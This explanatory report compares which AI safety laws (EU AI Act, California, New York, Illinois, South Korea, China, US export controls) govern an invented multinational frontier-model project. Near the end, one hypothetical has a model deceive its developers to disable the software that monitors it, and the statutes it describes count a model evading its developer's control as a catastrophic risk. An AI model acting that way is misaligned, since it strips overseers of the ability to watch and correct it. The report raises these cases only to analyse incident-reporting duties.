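# Which jurisdiction's safety rules govern a multinational AI development project

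## What makes an AI project multinational, and when do rules conflict?

An AI development project is multinational when the people, money, data, computers or users it depends on are in more than one country. Each of those places is a jurisdiction, which means both a government that can make and enforce rules (a country, a US state, or a bloc such as the European Union) and the reach of that government's power. Several jurisdictions can claim authority over the same model, and international law has no rule for deciding which one prevails.

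The difficulty arises mostly with general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Firms typically built older, single-task systems to order, from their own data, on infrastructure inside one country. But *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a developer can build a general-purpose model in one country and very easily move it to another, even where the two countries disagree about whether its training or use is legal.

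The country that writes the rules may therefore not be the one harmed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, notes that harms may occur outside the country where a developer built or trained the system. It adds that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with these spillovers and with regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the rules are weakest to avoid stricter ones. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), good rules at home do not keep out failures and misuse that begin under weak rules elsewhere, because these spread through shared infrastructure and supply chains.

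It is less clear how much arbitrage happens. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work elsewhere, but he reasons from incentives and names no developer that has moved. Bengio and colleagues write that coordination also has drawbacks, including lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and long negotiations between governments that want different things.

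### One project in seven parts

An invented project will serve as the test case throughout. A company based in California had revenue of $2 billion last year. Its research team designs a large language model in London. The company trains the model in a data centre in a Gulf state, using 3 × 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The training data includes records from German hospitals. Employees in New York use the model for their own work before anyone outside the company has access to it, which is called internal deployment. The company then releases the model in the EU and South Korea.

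| Part of the project | Where it lies | What a government there might regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Company | California | The developer's conduct and records |
| Staff | London | Research work on British soil |
| Funder | California (the company pays for itself) | Conditions attached to the money |
| Training data | Germany | Collection, use and export of the records |
| Computing site | A Gulf state | The data centre and what runs in it |
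| Internal users | New York | Use before release |
| Outside users | EU and South Korea | Release and everyday use |

The invented company is deliberately well above all the size thresholds below, so any doubt about which rules apply comes from geography rather than scale. New York's new law on the largest AI models starts at 10^26 operations and puts its fuller duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. South Korea also uses 10^26, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A foreign AI company may also have to appoint a representative in Korea if its total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won (about $662 million), according to the US International Trade Administration.

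Some rows of the table can be divided further. A public agency or foundation that funded the work could attach its own conditions to the grant, and these would apply even when the money was spent in another country. For the computing site, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a distinction between the territory where the computers stand, the nationality of the company that provides them and the nationality of the firm that sold the chips, and all three can differ. The computers that train a model can also be different from the ones that later answer users' questions, and cloud companies now let customers confine that later processing to chosen regions. For example, a developer could train a model in the Gulf and serve Europeans from machines in Europe.

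### On what grounds a government claims authority

Making a rule and enforcing it are separate powers. In *Extraterritoriality*, an encyclopedia entry on international law, Kamminga (2020) traces the distinction to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, an international court's ruling on a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. A government may make rules about events abroad if it has a sufficient connection with them, but it may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without that state's permission. Kamminga sets out several kinds of connection. Some mainly concern crimes such as torture or terrorism, and three matter most for AI.

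The simplest basis for jurisdiction is territory, since a government regulates what happens within its borders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The invented company's internal use in New York would probably be enough, even if it never sold the model there. The policy-tracking firm MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that California's comparable law has no such limit, and that the limit could help New York's law survive a constitutional challenge over interstate trade. The Gulf country is the host state, meaning the state where the data centre is located, so it has a territorial claim over the training run.

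Nationality lets a government regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated each. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because they could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. Still, it shows that a country cannot avoid foreign regulation just by building data centres at home. If an American company runs the Gulf data centre, the US government can claim authority over it, as can the host state. Establishment is a similar but looser tie. An organisation with a seat or branch in a place comes under that place's rules even if its owners are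 foreign.

The remaining ground is the effects principle, under which a government regulates conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. South Korea's AI law, for example, covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025). The same table lists Japan's AI law as having no reach abroad. A closely related approach is market access, where a government makes compliance a condition of selling in its market. Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning that they make it available there for the first time, wherever they are based.

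Conditions on market access can cover work done long before a product is sold. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament proposal to keep models off the EU market unless their developers followed EU copyright rules in training, even when the training took place elsewhere. The proposal has no legal force, and it is unclear whether it would comply with world trade law. But it shows how a government might influence training in a foreign data centre over which it has no authority.

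Rules made on the second and third grounds are often extraterritorial, meaning they apply to conduct outside the territory of the government that made them. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) links the growth of such rules to multinational companies, the global economy and the internet, among other causes. Courts do not always let such rules apply abroad. Kamminga contrasts two rulings by the EU's top court. In 2011 it upheld the application of EU emissions trading to American airlines, but in 2019 it held that the "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines outside the EU to remove results. Kamminga observes that governments choose among the grounds to suit their policies.

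Many of these claims are hard to enforce. South Korea may write a rule that covers the California company, but its officials cannot enter the Gulf data centre without the host state's permission. They have to act through a local representative, impose fines, or rely on the company's wish to keep its Korean customers. A developer with no office, assets or customers in a country has little to fear from its rules, however broad they are.

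### When several rules apply at once

Most of the time, a company can comply with all the rules at once. The RAISE Act describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, and the AI Act leaves the EU's data-protection law in force. The invented company would have to file a disclosure statement in New York, probably appoint a representative in Seoul, and handle the hospital records as European data law requires. These tasks don't conflict, but they cost money. Aryan Sharma, in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), argues that the cost weighs most on mid-sized firms, which lack the legal departments of the largest companies.

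Rules of the same kind can also differ in strictness. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and California gives it 15 days, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. But New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections, so neither law is stricter overall, and the two have to be compared rule by rule.

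A true conflict arises when obeying one country's law means breaking another's. Kamminga gives the example of a 1996 United States law that penalised foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. Some of the affected governments responded with "blocking statutes", which forbade their firms to comply, so those firms could not obey both laws. The United States eventually suspended enforcement after strong diplomatic protests.

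In AI, true conflicts are most likely to arise over data. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws compelling their companies to hand over data to the government wherever it is stored. If an American agency ordered the California company to produce the German hospital records and European law forbade the transfer, the company would have to break one law or the other.

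Rules truly conflict only where one government requires what another prohibits. Strict rules are easy to confuse with conflicting ones. Sharma cites the €290 million fine that the Dutch data-protection authority imposed on Uber for sending European drivers' data to the United States without sufficient safeguards, but Uber could have complied by adding the safeguards. When one country permits what another bans, a company can comply with both by refraining. Even when rules do conflict, a company can sometimes escape by leaving one of the two countries, if it can bear the loss.

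### Safety, research ethics and data

This report has so far used "rules" for three bodies of law with different purposes. Safety rules protect the public from what a model might do. Regulators ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its developer's control, and what the developer has done about these risks. The size of the training run, the model's release or its use usually triggers these rules.

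Research-ethics rules protect research participants. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve research on people before it starts. The committee checks consent and whether the study is worth the risks to participants. It does not normally consider how the finished product might affect other people years later.

Data rules govern how organisations collect, use and transfer information about identifiable people. They attach to the information itself, so they can apply even when nobody is running an experiment or has released a model. They may also affect people who never handled the original records. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* raises the case of someone who takes a finished model, perhaps trained in breach of European data law, and adapts it for a local purpose. How European regulators should treat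 that person is unsettled.

The German hospital records show why approval on one issue does not settle the others. An ethics committee might accept the study because the hospitals removed the patients' names, but a data-protection authority might still object to exporting the records to the Gulf because someone could work out who the patients are. Even if both bodies approved, the finished model could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to patients. Clinical trials and research consortia have mainly had to settle disputes about ethics, data and participant safety, so their solutions may need changing before they suit a technology whose worst effects could fall on people outside the project.

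### Four ways to settle who decides

The default is separate national approval, in which each country reviews the part of the project on its own territory and can refuse it. The Gulf state would decide on the training run, Germany on the hospital records and South Korea on release to Koreans. Governments don't have to trust each other's judgment, but none of them has to review the whole project.

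Strictest-standard adoption means applying the most demanding rule of any country involved to the whole project. If one country required outside testing before release, the company would do that testing for every country. A developer can adopt this policy without waiting for governments to agree. It cannot resolve a true conflict between two laws, because no standard satisfies both.

Under lead-site approval, one country, regulator or committee reviews the project on behalf of all the others. For example, a British regulator might examine a model because the research team works in London, and the other governments would rely on its decision. This avoids repeated reviews, but everyone depends on the competence and independence of a single reviewer.

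Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own system but accepts the others' approvals. This usually depends on equivalence, a finding that another country's rules, though different, protect people as well as one's own. For example, South Korea might accept an EU assessment of the model, and the EU might accept a Korean one. Neither would have to copy the other's law or give up the power to carry out assessments itself.

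## Which AI safety laws apply to such a project today?

As of December 2026, AI laws in the EU, California and South Korea cover the hypothetical project, and New York's will join them on 1 January 2027. The developer has to assess its model, publish certain documents and report accidents, but in most places it can train and release a model without official approval. China is the main exception. An AI project therefore mostly faces separate duties in each jurisdiction rather than separate approvals, and companies that neglect those duties can be fined afterwards.

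### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the largest fines of these laws and applies far beyond Europe. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's current wording. Article 2(1) lists seven groups that have duties or rights under the Act, and two of them matter most to a company with no European office.

One such law is the market-access rule described earlier, which covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and markets it under its own name. Supplying a model for free in the course of business also counts as placing it on the market. The invented company would become a provider when it first offered the model to Europeans, and moving its headquarters or its data centre would not change that.

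The other way the Act can apply depends on where people use the results. The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU (a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This rule applies to AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot, and not to a model on its own. Suppose the New York employees build a tool on the unreleased model and use it to rank job applicants for a client in Paris. The Act could apply because the client uses the ranking in Paris, even though the company has released nothing in Europe. The practical effect would be small for now, because the Act generally classes recruitment tools as high-risk and the duties for that class don't start until December 2027.

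A provider's duties grow with the size of the model. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an EU notice reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. The provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

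The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The invented model used thirty times that number of operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it deliberately, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

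A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before release. This is a person or firm in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out certain duties for the provider, such as keeping documents for the regulator. The representative gives officials someone to contact in the EU. The invented company's London office could not serve as the representative, since Britain is outside the EU.

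These duties took effect in stages, with the first bans on AI practices applying from 2 February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, and that the Commission could not impose penalties before 2 August 2026, a date that has now passed. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For the invented company, 3% would be $60 million.

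The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed some of the dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). CMS reports that it postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products such as machinery. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The postponement gives the invented company little relief, because its main duties are those for general-purpose models.

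The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. According to the recitals, a provider that doesn't intend its system to produce such material is still liable if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. If the invented model can make pictures, the company needs those safeguards before it offers a product in Europe.

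### Three American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), although members of Congress have proposed several. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this a state-led approach. The first state law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, then rewrote it through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) came third.

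The California, Illinois and New York texts share many definitions almost word for word. All three set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and the threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million in revenue. The operations include any later fine-tuning by the same developer, and the revenue includes that of affiliates, such as an organisation that controls the developer. A small laboratory could therefore count as a large frontier developer if a wealthy parent company had funded the project.

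All three laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
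- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. In effect, each company writes much of the standard the state will hold it to. A developer with a cautious framework risks penalties that it might avoid with a vaguer one, although the laws also prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

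The differences are mostly in timing, procedure and the connection with the state.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Connection with the state | None specified | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly there | Needed for the filing duty only |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
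| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the invented company's engineers had good evidence of an incident at nine on a Monday morning, its report would be due in New York by nine on Thursday, even if the investigation was still going on. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

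These deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the hypothetical model from the Gulf data centre, the theft alone would not require the company to report it to any of the three states.

The amended New York text is the clearest on geography, and it keeps the territorial limit quoted earlier. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so it does not describe employees using their own company's model. The invented company's use in New York therefore brings it under the law only if that use counts as "operating", which the law does not define. It probably does, and the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law could settle the point through regulations.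 Large developers with activity in New York must file a disclosure statement with that office and pay a share of its costs.

California's law has no such limit, so, read literally, it covers any company anywhere that has trained a large enough model. This hardly matters for the invented company, which has its headquarters in the state. The law's definition of "deploy" has no geographical limit either, so California would require a transparency report for the European and Korean release even if no Californian could use the model.

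Illinois's law falls between the two because only its duty to file a disclosure statement depends on developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. Its clauses on frameworks, audits and incidents have no geographical limit, so on a literal reading they cover the invented company, even though it has no office or customers in Illinois. A court might well read them more narrowly. MultiState suggests that New York's clause could protect the state's law from constitutional challenge, which implies that the California and Illinois laws are more exposed.

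The Illinois audit is the main new duty. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but is not required to decide whether the model is safe.

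Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states and nationwide. That is a fair description of the requirements the three laws share, but a company that complied only with California's law would fail to meet New York's deadline and filing duty and, later, Illinois's audit requirement.

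These penalties are small compared with Europe's. A first violation in any of the three states could cost the invented company at most $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. All three legislatures limited the main civil penalties to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to.

### South Korea and China

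South Korea's AI Basic Act, which reaches abroad as the previous section described, took effect on 22 January 2026. A company that offers generative AI there must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what the system produces. The developer of a system trained with at least 10^26 operations must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way of responding to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The invented company would probably have to do all of this and appoint a representative in Korea.

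Korean officials can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying a government order. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it would start imposing fines. So small a fine is unlikely by itself to change a large developer's plans, though a company that valued its Korean customers would have other reasons to comply.

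China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, and the Measures restrict political content. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, so in practice officials review a public chatbot before launch. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

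None of this affects the invented company unless it enters the Chinese market. If it later opened the service to users in Shanghai, it would face the closest thing to an approval requirement in any of these laws, along with content rules very different from those in Europe or the United States.

### Britain and the Gulf

Britain, where the research team works, has no statute on the safety of frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests some of them before release with the developers' agreement, but it cannot stop a launch. Existing regulators apply their ordinary powers to AI. If the London team handled the German hospital records, for instance, British data-protection law would apply to that work. No British law would require the team to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

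The Gulf states have mostly governed AI through national strategies, ethical guidelines and data-protection laws. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia, the region's largest hosts of AI data centres, has a law on the risks of frontier models comparable to California's or the EU's. The host state can still set conditions through planning permission, electricity supply or its contract with the operator.

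US law also affects the site, because advanced American chips generally need an export licence to go to the Gulf. The US government can attach security conditions to the licence, but these mainly concern who gets access to the chips and don't amount to a review of the model's safety. The training run, the most expensive part of the project, takes place where the local safety rules are among the weakest.

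### The laws applied to the invented project

The table below shows which laws apply to each part of the project. "Perhaps" means the literal text seems to apply but a court might disagree. Britain and the Gulf have no column because they have no comparable law.

| Part of the project | EU AI Act | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027–28) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
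| Company (California) | Covered on EU release; needs a representative | Covered | Covered through its New York use | Covered, perhaps | Covered on Korean release; probably needs a representative | No |
| Staff (London) | No | Whistleblower rules, perhaps | No | Whistleblower rules, perhaps | No | No |
| Funder (California) | No | Revenue counts if it controls the developer | As California | As California | No | No |
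| Training data (Germany) | Public summary of training data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Computing site (Gulf) | Operations count towards 10^25 | Operations count towards 10^26 | As California | As California | Operations count towards 10^26 | No |
| Internal users (New York) | Only if people in the EU use the output | Risk summaries | Brings the model under the law; risk summaries | Risk summaries, perhaps | No | No |
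| Outside users (EU and South Korea) | Release brings the model under the Act | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, perhaps | Release brings the model under the Act | No |

Most of these laws apply because of the company or the model's users. Having chips in the Gulf or researchers in London does not trigger any of them. Computing operations count towards the thresholds wherever the company performs them.

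The entries for London staff are there because California's definition of a protected employee does not depend on where the person works. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. The company must also inform them of their rights, for example by posting a notice in every workplace it maintains, which taken literally includes the London office. It is much less certain that a researcher in London could win a case under Californian law.

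The row for training data leaves out European data-protection law, which could be a bigger obstacle for the company than anything in the table.

### No law outranks the others

By early 2027 the company will have duties under at least four of these laws, and complying with one does not excuse it from the others. Under the California, Illinois and New York laws, the requirements apply in addition to those of other laws. The AI Act applies regardless of what the law of a provider's home country requires.

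One law outranks another only within a single legal system. In the United States, valid federal law overrides state law, and California's act expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. EU law takes precedence over the national laws of member states. No treaty or court sets a similar order of precedence among the laws of the EU, California and South Korea.

The company also cannot just follow the strictest law. Suppose the released model gives a patient in Munich the wrong dose for a medicine, and the patient suffers serious harm. This is a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes serious harm to one person's health. It probably does not count in California, New York or Illinois, because nobody lost control of the model and the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk as those states define it.

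Suppose the model, during ordinary work in the New York office, deceives its developers to disable the software that monitors it, and nobody is hurt. If the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, New York and California both require a report. The EU definition covers only incidents that lead to actual harm or to a breach of fundamental-rights law, so the company might have nothing to report there.

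## Can a developer avoid a country's rules by training elsewhere or not releasing the model?

A developer can avoid only some of a country's rules in these ways. Most of the laws described above apply because of who the developer is or where its users are, so moving a training run abroad changes little. Keeping a model inside the company works better, particularly in Europe, and a developer that refuses to supply a market can shift some legal duties onto other firms. Developers could also get around American export controls by renting computers in a third country, until the United States tightened the controls in November 2026.

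### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can profit from a model without selling it, by having it write code, run experiments or help design the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in 2026, cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. Internal versions can also be riskier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that staff often use versions that comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal system change its code or start training runs. The paper compares how the AI Act, the California and New York laws and a federal bill treated internal use as of January 2026, and finds gaps in all four.

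The AI Act applies to an AI system when its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but it applies to a general-purpose model only when the provider places the model on the market. On a quick reading, a company could therefore use an unreleased model for years without having to meet any of the duties for general-purpose models.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, narrows that gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Employees rarely work with a model alone, because they need an interface to use it and usually want to connect it to files and other software. Kwon and Casper therefore conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in everyday use.

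Kwon and Casper leave out an exception in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a model that only sorts the company's invoices, but probably not one that writes most of the code for its next commercial model, though the company could argue that its engineers would have managed without it. Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal use "an open question", which seems a fairer summary than Kwon and Casper's.

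The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper think this exemption ends once employees start using the model for real work. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", such as a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development does not qualify, because the aim is a product.

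For the invented company, location matters more than any of this. Its employees use the model in New York, which is not "own use in the Union". The Act could still apply if people in the EU used the output. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. A company whose staff and clients are all outside the EU could use its model internally for any length of time without coming under the Act.

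California and New York cover internal use more directly. A model used only internally needs no public transparency report, but a large developer must still send the state regular risk summaries and explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use. It must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally".

Neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results, so a company might describe six months of daily use by a small team as a trial. This ambiguity is probably less critical than Kwon and Casper say, because in the provisions they cite the word qualifies only the duty to review assessments. A company would have to provide the risk summaries however little it used the model.

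Verification is a bigger weakness. The states receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and adjusts it every day in February. By March the model might be much more capable, but the company might have had no reason to report anything. Officials can learn from New York's disclosure statements which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run internally.

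The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials stronger powers. Two senators introduced it in September 2025, and it has not become law. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that an internal model existed. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper argue that officials could do little about a developer that never released its model.

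### Training abroad

Where a model is trained matters little under the safety laws but more under laws that regulate training itself. Copyright law is the best-tested example. Training usually begins with copying text or images, and each country's copyright law governs copying within its territory.

EU law allows companies to copy material to analyse it by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects these opt-outs. According to Recital 106, this duty applies even if the copying took place outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by following lower standards elsewhere.

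João Pedro Quintais, in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, argues that the recital goes too far. Recitals are not binding, and this one extends the duty beyond the article it is supposed to explain. It also conflicts with the principle that the law of the place of copying decides whether copying is lawful. A company that copied books in a country that allowed it, then sold the finished model in Europe, would not have infringed EU copyright. The Commission might still penalise it under the AI Act for failing to respect EU copyright law. Quintais finds this odd because the company has broken no copyright law that applied to it.

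Other scholars defend the recital. Some treat it as an ordinary condition for entering the market, like a safety standard for imported toys. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can apply to the copying because copying is an essential step in producing a model that Europeans will use. Quintais replies that EU law treats the copying and the later release as separate acts. Alexander Peukert proposes, as a compromise, that the duty depend on whether the developer copied from websites on servers in the EU.

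Quintais agrees that copying from European servers would bring in EU law. If the invented company's software collected articles from a newspaper's server in Paris, the company would have to respect the newspaper's opt-out, even though it trained the model in the Gulf. The position is different if the company downloads a collection that someone else has made. Organisations such as Common Crawl, which gathers web pages for others to use, do not provide general-purpose models, so the AI Act's copyright duties do not apply to them. Quintais prefers a voluntary code of practice, in which developers promise to follow EU copyright rules wherever they train, but developers can decline to sign it.

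His objection is about the wording of the current law, not the EU's power to set conditions for its market. Legislators could largely address the objection by putting the condition in a binding article, as the European Parliament has proposed.

A British case shows how hard it can be to challenge training done abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it dropped its claims about training.

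Getty then relied on a British rule under which someone who imports an article can be liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If this argument had succeeded, British courts could have kept out some models because of how developers had trained them abroad. The High Court rejected it in November 2025, ruling that a model that does not store or reproduce the pictures is not a copy of them.

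The High Court's ruling may not be final. The judge allowed Getty to appeal because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Getty case shows that training abroad gives a developer a practical advantage, because the claimant has to prove where the training took place and the developer has most of the evidence. The case did not establish that training abroad is lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge recorded that the court had not decided the training claim.

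### Refusing to supply a market

Some companies stay out of a country to avoid its rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But a model can still reach a market its developer avoids, because other firms may build products on it and sell them there.

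The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models cover developers whose models reach the EU through other companies' products. Suppose a Canadian firm buys access to a developer's model, builds a tutoring app on it and sells the app in Spain. The developer would normally count as the model's provider and owe the AI Act's duties, even if it had no European customers of its own. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model, including as part of their own products. If the Canadian firm sells the app in Spain anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider.

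Under the guidelines, some firm is therefore always responsible, but it may be unable to do what the Act requires. The Canadian firm would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, and assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it might only be able to access over the internet. A careful firm would keep the app out of Europe, but others might sell it there without complying and hope to avoid detection.

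The guidelines are more lenient towards firms that adapt a model whose developer has not excluded the EU. As a rough guide, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For the invented model, a third would be 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. Almost no customer would use that much, so the original developer would normally remain responsible for the model.

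It is less clear what counts as excluding the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models grants no rights to individuals or companies based there, but it lets them use products that other firms build with the models. An American firm could apparently sell such a product in Germany without breaching the licence, so it is doubtful whether the licence excludes the EU clearly enough. Only the EU's courts can settle this, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind them.

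### Renting computers abroad

A developer that cannot get chips at home may be able to rent them abroad and use them over the internet. The United States has addressed this more directly than any other government, although its concern is national security and its main target is China.

The older American controls applied to the chips themselves. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports official guidance confirming that the requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries. The controls were less effective when a Chinese company rented computing time from, say, a Malaysian company that owned the chips.

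A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, covers that arrangement. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, regardless of where the data centre is.

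Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many H100s would take about 30 years to complete the invented company's training run, so the threshold is far below what a leading developer needs.

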